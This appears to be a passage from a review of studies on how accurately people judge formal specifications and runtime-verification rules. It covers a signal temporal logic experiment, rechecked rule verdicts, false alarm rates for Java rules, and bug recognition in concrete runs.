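In the most direct test, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people whether sets of signal temporal logic constraints would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a simple capture-the-flag game. Participants were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to accept specifications, so they did worse on the invalid ones, which an inspector most needs to catch. They were about as confident when wrong as when right, and people who knew formal methods were particularly prone to overconfidence. The participants had not written the specifications or worked with the system for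 long, so a program's own developers might do better.

Simple rules may be easier to judge. Le Goues and Weimer rechecked 120 of their own verdicts on two-event rules, using source code and documentation, and changed only one. This suggests that their verdicts were consistent, but it doesn't establish that they were accurate, because the same team made both judgements.

People also find it hard to predict which rules will be useful. The researchers who wrote the Java rules had marked each one as an error, a warning or a suggestion. In Legunsen and colleagues' main study, the rules marked as errors had the highest false alarm rate, at 90.98%, compared with 76.84% for warnings and 88.09% for suggestions.

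Inspecting concrete runs may be more reliable than reading formulas. The designers in the diesel engine study recognised a bug in a simulated run, and the developer who used Synoptic recognised one in a diagram. Neither study tested whether the same people would have noticed the bug in a formula.
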